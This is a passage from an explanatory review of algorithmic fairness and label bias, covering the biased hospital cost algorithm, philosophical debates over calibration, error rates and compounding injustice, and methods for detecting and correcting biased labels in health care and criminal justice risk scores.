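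At the hospital, missed diagnoses would probably mean that the true gap in health was larger than the recorded one. If doctors had missed 20 percent of Black patients' conditions and 10 percent of white patients' conditions, for example, the 4.8 and 3.8 recorded conditions at the 97th percentile would correspond to 6.0 and 4.2 actual ones, a gap of 1.8 instead of 1.0. The gap would vanish only if doctors had missed at least 21 percent of white patients' conditions, even if they had missed none of Black patients' conditions. That is hard to believe, given that Black patients made fewer outpatient visits and had worse laboratory results.

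The finding of bias is therefore fairly safe, but the remedy is less so. A score trained on diagnosed conditions may still select too few Black patients, so the 26.7 percent in the experiment could be too low. In *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, a guide for health care organizations, Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) write that diagnoses and laboratory values are much less biased than costs but still depend on who shows up for care. They recommend checking a score against as many different measures of health as possible.

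### Predicting one thing while hoping for another

*On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2021) generalizes from the hospital study. It argues that an algorithm trained on a badly measured proxy can reproduce racial bias and spread it widely, and that this bias is distinct from other kinds and harder to detect.

The playbook illustrates the difference with the pulse oximeter, a device that estimates the oxygen in a patient's blood from the light that passes through the skin. Pulse oximeters are less accurate for Black patients, probably because their makers calibrated them mainly on white people. But they are designed to estimate the right quantity, so a researcher can find the error by comparing the readings with actual blood oxygen. When a score is designed to predict the wrong quantity, comparing its predictions with that quantity does not reveal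 the problem, so someone first has to specify what the score *should* predict.

Spending is only one example. In a table that credits the 2021 paper, the playbook lists other scores where what the hospital wants to know differs from what the score measures or predicts:

| Decision | What the hospital wants to know | What the score uses | Why groups may differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom to see first in the emergency room | Who needs immediate attention | A nurse's rating and the resources the patient is likely to use | Equally urgent patients use different amounts of care depending on race and insurance |
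| Where to send a patient after a hospital stay | Who can live at home without help | Physical mobility and daily activities | The same limitation is harder to live with on a low income |
| How to schedule clinic visits | Who will choose not to come | All missed appointments | Some patients face more obstacles to getting there |
| Whom to offer preventive care | Who will develop a disease | A diagnosis code on an insurance bill | Coding depends on the doctor, the hospital and the insurance |
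| How bad a patient's knee arthritis is | The severity of the disease | What a radiologist sees on an x-ray | Radiologists miss some causes of pain that affect underserved groups |

The entry on missed appointments is like the court data, where a defendant who could not get a ride to court counts the same as one who fled.

Obermeyer and colleagues tested the emergency room example at a large academic medical center. They studied the index that nearly every emergency department in the United States uses to decide who waits. Doctors and experienced nurses listed the critical conditions they would not want to miss, and the team looked for these in the patients' records. The index identified these conditions much more reliably in white patients than in Black patients. The researchers focused mainly on missed cases because an unnecessary early assessment does little harm and a long wait can be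 fatal.

The playbook describes the wrong target as by far the more common cause of bias in the work it draws on. That work involved organizations that had asked for help or agreed to collaborate, so it is not a survey of the scores in use. The table lists only reasons to suspect bias, and each entry would need its own check against a better measure. Still, the examples come from quite different parts of medicine, and in each of them the label is something that a hospital or insurer recorded for another purpose.

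### What has happened since

On October 25, 2019, the date of the issue of *Science* that carried the study, New York's financial and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group about the product, Impact Pro. According to the Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm*, they told the company to show that the algorithm did not discriminate by race or to stop using it. The researchers were already working with the maker without pay and hoped to include a better label in a future version.

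Obermeyer (2024), in *AI will transform medicine and the health care system*, told the Senate Finance Committee that many of the biased algorithms his team had studied were still in use. He did not say whether Optum's was one of them. The 84 percent reduction was a test result and does not show that the company changed the product it sells. Obermeyer also complained that many developers still describe cost predictions as predictions of "health risks" or "health needs," which makes it hard for a hospital to know what it is buying. In his view, the problem extends beyond race, because poorer, rural and less educated patients also get less care than they need, and their lower spending makes them look healthier than they are.

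The choice between costs and conditions has become a standard test case for methods of detecting label bias, including the one in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*. The hospital's records are confidential, so Obermeyer and colleagues released their code and an artificial data set with similar statistical patterns to let others repeat the analysis.

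Some newer scores predict how often patients will use care instead of what it will cost. *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* describes an audit of a model that predicts emergency visits and unplanned hospital stays. The model's developers trained it on equal numbers of patients with and without such an event. Since far fewer than half of all patients have one, the predictions were much too high. For example, if 10 percent of all patients have such an event, a model trained this way gives a patient with a true risk of 10 percent a predicted risk of 50 percent.

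For hospital stays, the predictions were less inflated for Black and Hispanic patients than for white patients, which the auditors describe as slightly better calibration. But when a hospital ranks patients for a limited number of places, less inflated scores put a group at a disadvantage. Suppose 12 percent of Black patients and 10 percent of white patients with a prediction of 50 percent are hospitalized. The prediction is closer to the truth for the Black patients, but they rank no higher than the white patients despite being at higher risk. The audit found a similar gap in emergency visits, which were more frequent among Asian American, Pacific Islander and multiracial patients than among white patients with the same prediction.

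Changing the label from spending to visits removes differences in price, such as the cost of a specialist, but visits still depend on access to care. Visits can also overstate illness where spending understates it, because people without a regular doctor may go to the emergency room for problems that others take to a clinic.

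## Whether an accurate score can still be unfair

Suppose the label is perfect, so that police records show every crime and no false arrests, and hospital files show every illness. Suppose also that the developer has used all the information available. People still disagree about whether such a score must be calibrated within groups to be fair, and whether a court or hospital that relies on a calibrated score can still wrong someone.

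### People, coins and rooms

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, tests eleven proposed conditions for fairness by looking for a clearly fair predictor that violates them. In his example, each person is randomly given a coin labeled with its true chance of landing heads, then randomly assigned to room A or room B. The task is to predict whose coin will land heads. The obvious method uses the number on the label as the person's score and predicts heads whenever it is above 50 percent. No other method could do better, and it does not use the room assignments.

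If the coins land exactly as often as their labels suggest, the results could look like this:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 75%, 8 at 12.5% | 10 at 60%, 10 at 40% |
| People who get heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Average score of people who get heads | 69% | 52% |
| Average score of people who get tails | 31% | 48% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
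| Heads predictions that are right | 75% | 60% |
| People predicted to get heads | 12 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

Room A happens to have coins whose flips are easy to predict, and room B has coins that are close to even. The predictor violates ten of the eleven conditions, although the base rates are equal. It satisfies only calibration within groups, because in either room, people with a given score get heads at the rate matching that score.

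Hedden concludes that none of the other ten conditions is necessary for fairness, by which he means not treating individuals worse because of their group. He accepts that violating them can be evidence of a problem. His positive argument for calibration is short. If a score of 60 percent indicated different chances in different groups, its value as evidence would depend on a person's group, and relying on it would seem to treat people differently for that reason. (Hu's reference-class objection applies here, since everyone belongs to many groups.)

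Hedden doubts that calibration is sufficient for fairness. Fairness may also require a score to ignore group membership, and the two requirements can conflict. Suppose the coins have no labels, but we know that every coin in room A has a 10 percent chance of heads and every coin in room B has a 30 percent chance. We can calibrate the scores within each room only by basing them on the room. If one requirement has to go, Hedden would drop the requirement to ignore group membership.

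### Replies on behalf of equal error rates

The rooms in this example have no effect on anyone's coin, whereas race affects where people live, what schools they attend and how employers treat them. Hedden acknowledges the difference but argues that a single counterexample is enough to show that a condition is not necessary. That argument works against a condition meant to hold in every possible case, but not against the narrower claim that error rates should be equal when group membership has helped determine people's risk. Hedden also describes a version with real people, some of whom have high risks because of past unfairness, but he again assigns them to rooms at random, so the rooms are still unrelated to the unfairness. Hu warns more generally about theories of fairness built on such stylized cases.

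*People are not coins* (Hertweck, 2023) summarizes a reply to Hedden by Hertweck and three other researchers, who hold that morally distinct types of prediction need different fairness constraints. The types certainly differ, since the label on a coin gives the chance for that coin, while a recidivism score is based on what other people with similar records did.

The argument for equal error rates is that people who are alike in the relevant way should be treated alike, which Elzayn and Goldin describe as a principle of horizontal equity. If two defendants will both stay out of trouble, a court has no good reason to give one a higher score because of his race. The unfairness grows with the average gap between groups. But nobody knows at the time who will stay out of trouble. A judge can treat people alike only on the basis of what she can see, and equally risky people may turn out differently.

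Hellman (2020) argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* that a score's reliability bears on what a decision-maker should believe, but fairness usually concerns what people do, and what they should do also depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. In one of her examples, a juror is 75 percent sure that John punched Bill. The juror should vote to acquit John in a criminal trial, where convicting an innocent person is much worse than freeing a guilty one, but hold him liable in a civil trial, where the two mistakes are about equally bad.

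Hellman looks at the ratio of false positives to false negatives. If a court has a higher ratio for one group, it may be treating false positives as less serious when they happen to that group. In ProPublica's data, COMPAS made about three false positives for every two false negatives among Black defendants, and about three for every four among white defendants.

However, equal treatment can also produce unequal ratios. In the coin example, room A has three false alarms and one miss, and room B has four of each. The 50 percent threshold gives both mistakes the same weight in both rooms, so the difference comes only from the mix of coins. Hellman's abstract describes an unequal ratio as a reason to suspect unfairness, not as unfairness itself. The Broward ratio is a good reason to investigate. Hu notes that other philosophers go further, including David Gray Grant, who argued in 2023 that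 fairness requires equal error rates.

### Whether calibration is always required

Another of Hellman's examples casts doubt on whether fairness requires calibration. A professor gives an exam that measures women's knowledge more accurately than men's, because it has more multiple-choice questions than essays. The same grade is therefore better evidence of a woman's knowledge than of a man's. Hellman argues that we cannot tell whether this is unfair to men until we know whether the errors raise their grades, lower them or do both equally.

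*Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* similarly argues that people don't ordinarily regard a lack of calibration in hiring as unfair bias, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be different. For example, a strong reference may predict good work more reliably for applicants from one country than for those from another, but few people would call an employer biased merely for reading all references the same way.

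Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, argue that the answer depends on how people use the score. They imagine a film service that tells Ann and Bob how likely they are to enjoy each film. Its scores are calibrated for women but not for men. A film is worth +1 to someone who enjoys it and −1 to someone who does not, and skipping it is worth 0. If the true chance of enjoying a film is p, the expected value of watching it is

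p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1,

so Ann and Bob should watch whenever p is above 50 percent. If the true chances are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, Ann gains an average of 0.25 per film offered, which is the most anyone could get. Bob follows the same rule but gains less, because his scores lead him to watch some films he will probably dislike and skip some he would probably enjoy.

Equal error rates would not necessarily help Bob. Suppose he and Ann get equally many bad recommendations, but Ann has a 40 percent chance of enjoying each of those films and Bob has a 10 percent chance. Ann then loses 0.2 per film on average, and Bob loses 0.8.

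In their second case, a judge deciding on parole sets separate thresholds for men and women so that the error rates are equal. Men and women labeled "high risk" then reoffend at different rates. Loi and Heitz use the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen's definition of discrimination, which generally requires that one group be left worse off than another or that the treatment come from hostility or contempt. They count one unit of harm only when the judge keeps someone in prison who would not have reoffended. Neither sex is worse off by that measure, so they find no discrimination.

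The parole case is less convincing than the film case. The harm is equal only among people who would not reoffend. If half of 100 men and a fifth of 100 women would reoffend, and the judge wrongly keeps 20 percent of the others in prison, 10 men and 16 women are wrongly held, so the average woman is worse off. The case also does little to undermine Hedden's position, because the judge's underlying scores are calibrated even though the labels are not. Hedden already denies that a "high risk" label has to be equally reliable in every group.

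Calibration within groups therefore seems to matter most when someone reads a score as a probability and acts on it, as Bob and many judges and doctors do.

### True predictions and past wrongs

Hellman has also argued that relying on a true prediction can wrong the person it concerns. Hellman (2020) points out in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* that injustice can make data inaccurate, as when police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, but can also produce the facts that accurate data record. For example, a child whom the state sends to an underfunded school may really have fewer skills as an adult. Hellman emphasizes in the abstract of the 2023 version that better measurement cannot fix this second problem.

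Her principle against compounding injustice can be set out in four steps:

1. Someone has suffered an injustice that still affects them.
2. A decision-maker takes that injustice, or its immediate effects, as a reason for treating the person worse.
3. The decision adds to the harm that the injustice caused.
4. The decision-maker therefore shares responsibility for the added harm, which is a moral reason against the decision.

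Hellman's main example is a life insurer that charges a woman more because her partner has abused her. The higher price may be accurate, since abused women are more likely to die in the coming year, even if they leave. But the abuse has already harmed her, and the higher price adds to that harm. Hellman thinks the insurer should charge her the ordinary price and spread the cost over all its customers, though it may take a law to stop competitors from undercutting it.

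Changing the inputs does not necessarily avoid the problem. Hellman describes a Black man whose salary is low because employers discriminated against him. A lender replaces salary with credit history, health and marital status, but discrimination may have affected all of these too.

The reason against compounding an injustice can be outweighed. For example, Hellman does not think someone has to stay with an abusive partner because that partner was once abused. The reason can also apply when a decision-maker is not certain that injustice caused a person's disadvantage, and it is stronger the more likely it is that injustice was the cause.

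Consider a defendant who went to a school that the state unjustly underfunded, and who has never had steady work. His true risk of committing a burglary if released is 40 percent, but it would have been 20 percent if he had gone to a decent school. A court that detains everyone above 30 percent detains him. Jail adds to the harm of his poor schooling, so the third step holds. The second step is less secure. If the score counts unemployment against him, as COMPAS does, the court is using an effect of the injustice, though perhaps not an immediate one. The fourth step is more persuasive here than in the insurance case, because the state that is jailing him also underfunded his school.

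But if the court released 100 defendants like him, 40 of them would commit burglaries against people who were not responsible for the schools. The principle gives the court a reason to release him or look for something milder than jail, but not necessarily a sufficient one. It could plausibly decide the matter if his risk were 31 percent, but it would not if the risk were of murder. Hellman accepts that in hiring and lending the principle may change only the closest decisions.

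Health care differs from criminal justice because a high score brings help. If poor care has made a patient sicker, an accurate prediction of her need moves her up the list, which helps to repair the injustice. The principle matters when a hospital instead ranks patients by how much they would benefit. In the invented example from the previous section, the care program would prevent 0.2 hospital stays a year for a man with advanced heart and kidney failure, and 0.5 for a woman with diabetes. Suppose a nurse can do little for him now because doctors neglected him for years. Ranking him lower is accurate, but it uses the neglect against him. Yet if he gets the last place in the program, the woman would have 0.5 more hospital stays a year, and she did nothing to cause his illness.

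### Doubts about compounding injustice

Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, suspects that Hellman's examples are persuasive for reasons other than the one she gives. The victims in her examples are already badly off through no fault of their own, and it is worse to burden such people, whatever caused their trouble. An insurer that treats abuse as just another pricing factor may also seem to accept the abuse.

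To separate these reasons from Hellman's principle, Eidelson imagines a state that uses a personality test to decide which prisoners to release early. The test measures a tendency toward violence, and one prisoner does badly on it because of abuse he suffered as a child. The state would use the test even in a world without child abuse. Eidelson thinks the state owes this prisoner what it owes anyone else who is equally badly off, dangerous and responsible for his situation. Hellman replies that their intuitions may simply differ.

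To test those intuitions, suppose that two defendants both have a 40 percent risk of burglary. One grew up in poverty because an employer cheated his parents, and the other because his parents fell ill. It would be hard to tell the second man that he must stay in jail because nobody was to blame for his childhood. Hellman discusses a prisoner whose father and brother are also in prison, and she does not rule out a reason against compounding misfortune similar to the one against compounding injustice. But if misfortune counts as much as injustice, the case for leniency rests mostly on how badly off people are. Hellman's principle is more distinctive when the decision-maker, or the state it belongs to, committed the original wrong.

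Eidelson's own objection is that accurate selection tends to preserve the pattern of inequality across society. When disadvantage follows race, people come to use race as a sign of other things, such as a lack of skills. Those who expect to be turned away then have less reason to acquire the skills, which confirms the stereotype. Disadvantage also spreads through segregated neighborhoods and social networks. Even a perfect predictor would tend to preserve this pattern, because people who have had fewer opportunities will on average do worse on whatever it predicts.

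This objection depends on consequences, not on how the pattern arose or whether the score wrongs the person it disfavors. It can therefore favor the stricter rule. In Eidelson's example, a bank relaxes its standards to approve more Black applicants. If many of them default and lose their homes, the change could make the pattern worse.

### One threshold for everyone

Corbett-Davies and Goel defend a simpler policy of estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible, using race or sex if that helps, and then applying the same threshold to everyone. They find this attractive because it treats equally risky people the same and, with the right threshold, produces the best overall balance of benefits and drawbacks in every group. They add that the scores will usually be calibrated, but that this is not the policy's appeal.

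To see why, take their earlier assumption that society would detain four people to prevent one violent crime. If detention costs 1 unit, a violent crime costs 4. Detaining a person with risk r prevents an expected 4r units of harm, so it is worthwhile only if

4r > 1, or r > 25 percent.

The person's race does not appear in this calculation. Now compare the two thresholds that would equalize false positive rates in Broward County, 17 percent for white defendants and 31 percent for Black defendants. Consider 100 white defendants with a 20 percent risk and 100 Black defendants with a 28 percent risk:

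| | White defendants, 20% risk | Black defendants, 28% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Decision with separate thresholds | Detain | Release |
| Decision with one threshold of 25% | Release | Detain |
| Violent crimes if released | 20 | 28 |
| Cost of those crimes | 80 units | 112 units |
| Cost of detaining all 100 | 100 units | 100 units |

Both policies jail 100 people, but the single threshold prevents eight more violent crimes. With separate thresholds, the white defendants are jailed while higher-risk defendants go free. The Black defendants benefit, but 28 people become victims of violent crime. If those victims are also Black, as is often the case, the policy causes Black people 112 units of harm to spare them 100. Anyone who wants to give up the single threshold has to explain to the white defendants and the victims why they should bear this harm.

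The victims may be as badly off as the defendants and may have suffered the same injustices, so neither Hellman's principle nor a concern for the badly off removes the harm to them. This seems a strong reason to use a single threshold for serious violence.

The calculation assumes that detaining one person harms society as much as detaining another. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that a single threshold may be wrong when decisions have large effects on other people or change how people behave over time. They mention that a bank might set different standards for different groups to improve the distribution of wealth in the long run. The patterns of inequality that concern Eidelson are an effect of this kind. If jailing a Black defendant did 20 percent more harm overall because so many of his neighbors were already in jail, the threshold for him would rise from 25 to 30 percent. But if violent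 crime also did 20 percent more harm in his neighborhood, the threshold would go back to 25 percent. Choosing the threshold therefore requires evidence about both harms.

Separate risk thresholds for Black and white people are easier to defend for minor offenses, where releasing someone puts others at less risk. Hedden cites the legal scholar Aziz Huq, who suggests using them, but only for less serious, nonviolent crimes.

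Supporters of separate thresholds still have reason to want accurate scores. Eidelson cites economists who advise decision-makers concerned about a group's racial makeup to leave the predictions alone and change how they use them, for example by setting different thresholds. Distorting the scores would hide who was taking on which risk.

### Changing what a high score leads to

All of these arguments start from the assumption that a high score leads to detention. In *Bias In, Bias Out*, Mayson (2019) questions this assumption. She compares prediction to a mirror held up to the past. If the predicted event was more common among Black people than among white people in the data, an accurate score will predict it more often for Black people.

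Mayson rejects three common responses to racial disparity in risk scores. Removing inputs correlated with race makes the score less accurate, and an accurate score will still show the disparity. Adjusting the scores to equalize results between races means ranking people within their own race instead of estimating their individual risk. Abandoning algorithms leaves the predictions to judges, who also rely on the past, but less openly and less consistently.

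She expects judges' predictions to be as racially unequal as an algorithm's. This is plausible when the inequality comes from real differences in risk, since an experienced judge will notice those differences too. It is less certain when the records are biased, because a judge may discount a Black man's arrests, as the New Orleans lawyers did. But a judge may also have prejudices that a formula lacks.

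Mayson proposes two reforms. First, officials should decide which risks matter, such as serious crime, and should not jail people based on a prediction if no data measure that risk fairly. They should not settle for predicting "any arrest" just because it is easier to measure. Second, where the data are sound, officials should respond to high risk with support instead of restraint whenever they can. For example, a defendant who is likely to miss court could get a ride, and one whose risk comes from addiction could get treatment.

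Hedden reaches a similar view through an analogy with traffic. Charging drivers to enter a city at rush hour reduces congestion but is hard on poor commuters. A government could exempt them, but it would do better to keep the charge and cut their taxes. Similarly, it may be better to keep an accurate score and deal with injustice elsewhere, including in how people act on the score. Hedden admits that this may be politically impossible or outside a developer's control, in which case there may be good reason to change or abandon a score that is itself fair.

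Replacing detention with support would change who is harmed by the errors. Taking the arrests in ProPublica's data at face value:

| | Black defendants | White defendants | If a flag means detention | If a flag means support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, no new arrest | 805 | 349 | They lose their freedom for no benefit | They get help they may not have needed |
| Not flagged, new arrest | 532 | 461 | They go free and reoffend | They miss help that might have prevented a new offense |

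Which defendants have the stronger complaint about COMPAS depends on how its scores are used, even when the scores and their errors stay the same. If a high score leads to detention, the false positive rate matters most to defendants, and Black defendants have the stronger complaint. If it leads to support, the false negative rate matters more, and white defendants have the stronger complaint because COMPAS missed a larger share of the white defendants who were arrested again. Unneeded help is also a much smaller harm than unneeded jail.

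Support also avoids much of the conflict between Hellman's principle and the interests of victims. If the man from the underfunded school gets job training because of his 40 percent risk, the state is using the effects of his poor schooling to help him. If the training works, fewer people are burgled. A drop in his risk to 25 percent would also put him below the court's 30 percent threshold, so he could go home.

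That depends on the training working soon enough. A risk score does not show who would benefit from a program, just as a prediction of illness does not show which patients a nurse can help. Support can also turn into restraint if a missed appointment counts as a violation and sends the person to jail. If a defendant is likely to seriously hurt someone within days, a court may have no form of support that works in time, so it still has to decide how high the risk must be to detain him.

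## Finding and reducing label bias

Most remedies for label bias work well only if someone measures the target itself, at least in a sample of people. This is often possible in health care, where a hospital can test patients' blood for diabetes. It is mostly impossible for crime, because a court cannot find out about every crime a defendant commits. In criminal justice, the same remedies therefore depend on assumptions that nobody can check.

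### Testing a score on a second outcome

The simplest check is to repeat the calibration test with an outcome the developer did not use in training, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with chronic conditions. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) advises developers to look for several possible labels before choosing one.

If the files contain no better outcome, an agency can measure the target itself in a sample. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues note that a sample too small to train a model may still be large enough to compare models. Suppose patients in two groups have the same score, but 20 percent of one group and 40 percent of the other are ill. If a clinic tests 100 randomly chosen patients from each group, the gap will be about three times its standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation), so the clinic will probably detect it.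 The clinic would need roughly 1,000 patients from each group to detect a gap between 20 and 25 percent.

The sample has to include people who rarely see a doctor, or it will miss the same illnesses that ordinary records miss. For crime, the nearest equivalent is a survey that asks people about their own offenses, but they may not admit them. Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, mention such surveys but still consider the true crime rate unobtainable.

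### Screening for distorted labels

Two methods from 2025 are meant to flag label bias without any new measurements. AEquity, the method in *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, compares labels that a hospital already has. It uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each patient's data and then reconstructs the original from the compressed version:

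1. Take a small sample with equal numbers of Black and white patients, and sort them into high and low risk by one possible label, such as total costs.
2. Train the autoencoder on the high-risk patients of one race, using more and more of them, and record how quickly its errors shrink.
3. Convert that curve into an estimate of how many patients the network needs to learn the group's patterns.
4. Do the same for the other race and for the other labels, and choose the label with the smallest gap between the races.

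The idea is that if a label picks out similar patients of both races, a model should need about the same number of patients from each race to learn it. The researchers tested this on 1,024 patients, about 3 percent of the health care data available to them. With total costs as the label, the model needed about 39 percent more patients of one race than of the other. With chronic conditions, the gap was too small to distinguish from zero. AEquity's results therefore supported using chronic conditions, the label that had worked better in the hospital study. Among low-risk patients, some gap remained with every label.

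A gap on this measure shows that the groups differ, but it need not mean that the label is biased. In a national health survey, the researchers found a larger gap for deaths within one year than for deaths within five, so they chose the five-year label. That choice, together with extra data on Black participants, reduced the racial gap in AUC by up to 80 percent. But there is no obvious reason why records of deaths within one year should be more distorted than records of deaths within five.

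AEquity could also miss a biased label. If doctors failed to diagnose a random 30 percent of the cases in one group, the diagnosed patients would still resemble everyone in that group who had the disease, and the comparison might show nothing unusual. Even when AEquity flags a label, someone has to supply a better one. The researchers could not test for label bias in their chest X-ray data because they lacked more reliable labels for comparison.

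Ceccon and colleagues take a different approach. They first measured how much damage biased labels do, using seven data sets. In the training data, they changed some of the disadvantaged group's favorable labels to unfavorable ones. (They counted "disease present" as favorable because it leads to treatment.) They then tested the models on unaltered labels. The table gives the gap between the groups in true positive rates, which here means the share of people with the favorable outcome whom the model identified:

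| Data and groups | No labels changed | 20% changed | All changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, men and women | 8 points | 21 points | 55 points |
| Chest X-rays, men and women | 1 point | 9 points | 48 points |
| COMPAS data, white and Black defendants | 17 points | 21 points | 15 points |

Removing the disadvantaged group from the training data usually did less harm, significantly widening the gap in only two of eight comparisons. When 20 percent of the labels were wrong, the gap was smaller without the group in six of the eight, though most of these differences could be due to chance. Adding more people from a disadvantaged group may therefore not help if their labels are bad.

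The COMPAS gap changed little because the other features in that data predict race only weakly. A model that cannot distinguish the groups applies what it learns from the bad labels to everyone and performs worse for both. In the income and X-ray data, the features predict sex almost perfectly, and most of the harm fell on women.

The researchers then proposed a "data bias profile," three numbers that describe a data set. The first compares the sizes of the groups, and the second measures how well the features predict group membership. The third is meant to detect label bias by comparing how well a model ranks people within each group, because wrong labels make a group's outcomes look less predictable. This third number rose in nearly all the data sets as the researchers changed more labels, but it barely rose on the COMPAS data.

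Ceccon and colleagues give no threshold for too much bias, and they acknowledge that it may be impossible to tell biased labels from real differences between groups. In Hedden's coin example, for instance, every label is correct, but the AUC is 0.80 in room A and 0.60 in room B, and the measure of label bias is 0.20. The experiments also treat the original arrest records in the COMPAS data as correct, so they show the effect of adding errors to those records but not how many errors the records already contained.

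### Training on a better label

A developer can train directly on a better measure of the target if one is available for enough people. At the hospital, changing the label from costs to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the patients selected. Research on knee pain shows that the better label can also come from patients themselves.

Doctors grade knee arthritis from X-rays, using a scale developed decades ago in white British populations. Black patients report much worse knee pain than other patients, and these grades explain little of the difference. The extra pain may come from outside the knee, for example from stress, or the grades may miss painful damage within it.

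In 2021, two researchers from the hospital study and three colleagues tested these explanations by training a neural network to predict each patient's reported pain from the X-ray alone. They used 25,049 X-rays from 2,877 patients to develop the network and tested it on 1,295 other patients:

| Comparison of Black patients with other patients | Gap in pain score |
|---|---|
| All patients | 10.6 points |
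| Patients with the same grade from doctors | 9.7 points |
| Patients with the same prediction from the network | 6.1 points |

The doctors' grades accounted for 9 percent of the racial gap in pain, and the network's predictions accounted for 43 percent. The predictions also explained more of the gaps by income and education. This suggests that much of the extra pain comes from something in the knee that the grades leave out.

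Reported pain is an imperfect label because stress affects it too. But the network's only input was the X-ray, so it could learn about outside causes only through clues in the image, such as signs of the patient's race. The researchers found that the network predicted pain better than the grades did even among patients of the same race, so it was doing more than recognizing race. Clues about race could still account for part of the 43 percent.

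The results also depended on whether the training data included the patients whom the old grades described badly. A network trained without any Black patients explained 2.3 times as much of the racial gap as the doctors' grades did, while networks trained on mixed groups of the same size explained 4.9 times as much on average.

The choice of label could affect who gets surgery, since patients with worse grades are more likely to have a knee replaced. In a simulation that used the network's predictions instead of these grades, the share of Black patients' knees that might qualify for surgery rose from 11 to 22 percent. The researchers did not observe how surgeons decide, and they could not test whether these patients would do better with surgery.

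The researchers who studied knee pain also could not say which features of the knee the network used. This is a reason for caution because, as Dartmouth Health describes, models trained on the same collection of knee X-rays could "predict" whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. Nothing in a knee shows this, so the models must have been using unintended patterns in the data. The knee pain researchers looked for such patterns and found no sign of them, but they wanted the result confirmed in other groups of patients.

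### Leaving features out

A developer who has only a poor label can still choose which features to use. Developers usually include every available feature because more information gives better predictions of the label. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that the extra information can also give worse predictions of the target.

Let Y′ be the label, Y the target, X the features already in the model and Z a feature that the developer might add. The score changes from E[Y′ | X] to E[Y′ | X, Z]. Measured against the *target*, the mean squared error changes by

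V − 2K.

V is the variance of the new scores among people with the same X, and K is the covariance between the new scores and the target among the same people. Both are averaged over all values of X. V is positive if adding Z changes anyone's score, so the error must then rise if K is zero or negative. When Z enters the formula as a simple weighted term, K is negative if, among people with the same X, Z's correlations with the label and the target have opposite signs.

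Opposite signs make a feature harmful, but the error also rises when K is positive and less than half of V. In the simple weighted case, this means that among people with the same X, the target changes with Z less than half as much as the label does.

In the earlier policing example, X is a person's past arrests and Z is the level of policing in the neighborhood. The label is future arrests, and the target is future offending. All quantities are measured in standard deviations from the average. Policing and offending each raise arrests with a weight of 0.4, and past and future offending have a correlation of 0.4. If the neighborhood has no effect on offending, then among people with the same number of past arrests, one more unit of policing goes with 0.37 more units of future arrests but 0.08 fewer units of future offending. Offending is lower in this comparison because fewer offenses lead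 to the same arrest record where policing is heavy.

| Score based on | Mean squared error for arrests | Mean squared error for offending |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (everyone gets the average) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Past arrests | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Past arrests and neighborhood | 0.84 | 1.14 |

When the model includes the neighborhood, its predictions of offending are worse than giving everyone the average. But if neighborhoods affect offending strongly enough, the model that includes them predicts it better.

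Zanger-Tishler and colleagues then used real records of 25,918 felony arrests in a large American county. They had data on later arrests but not on later crimes, so they simulated the crimes under different assumptions. Leaving out the neighborhood worked better if people in heavily policed areas offended less than others of the same age with the same number of past arrests. Including it worked better if they offended sufficiently more. A developer who has only arrest records cannot tell which assumption is true.

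Health data allow a real test because they include a measure of illness. Using the artificial data released with the hospital study, the researchers trained two models to predict future medical costs. One used 150 predictors, covering current health, past costs, age, sex and race. The other used only the 128 about current health. Regardless of how many places the program had, the smaller model found more of the patients who went on to have at least three chronic conditions. It also selected more Black patients.

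Past costs help predict future costs partly because they show who has been getting expensive care, so they are less useful for finding sick people who haven't been getting it. A hospital with data on illness would still do better to train on that data than to leave features out. Leaving features out is more useful to an organization that has only billing data, but it would have to choose which features to drop without being able to check the result. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues advise particular caution with features that have no direct connection to the risk.

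### Modeling the errors in the label

When a feature distorts the label, a developer can estimate the distortion and correct for it instead of dropping the feature. Mikhaeil and colleagues do this with Bayesian measurement models, which treat the target as an unknown quantity that gives rise to the label. The developer specifies how the target and the label are related and supplies priors, which are probability distributions for the model's unknown numbers before the data are considered.

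Their health example uses a published estimate that, among Americans with diabetes, 29 percent of those without insurance and 16 percent of those with it are undiagnosed. The model places everyone on a scale of severity. People above one threshold have diabetes, but doctors diagnose only those above a second, higher threshold, which is higher still for uninsured people. To match the estimate, the researchers set the distance between the two thresholds, in log-odds, at 0.21 for insured people and 0.38 for uninsured people.

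Adding that difference back corrects a score. For patients with a 10 percent chance of having a diabetes diagnosis, the corrected chance of having diabetes is about 14 percent if they are uninsured and about 12 percent if they are insured.

The researchers tested the measurement model on the diabetes survey described earlier, which included blood tests. Adding insurance status to an ordinary model trained on diagnoses made it understate uninsured people's risk even more, because uninsured people were less likely to have a diagnosis. The measurement model was well calibrated for both groups and did about as well as a model trained on the true outcomes. The share of patients it classified correctly rose only from 85.8 to 86.2 percent, so the main gain was in calibration.

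The correction depends on which cases doctors are assumed to miss, as well as how many. If doctors missed 29 percent of uninsured cases at every level of risk, an uninsured patient with a 60 percent chance of a diagnosis would have an 85 percent chance of diabetes. Under the severity model, in which doctors miss fewer cases among people at high risk, the chance is 69 percent. Both versions can match the published averages. The severity model also assumes that doctors never diagnose diabetes in a healthy person, that people report their diagnoses truthfully, and that the difference in missed cases depends on insurance.

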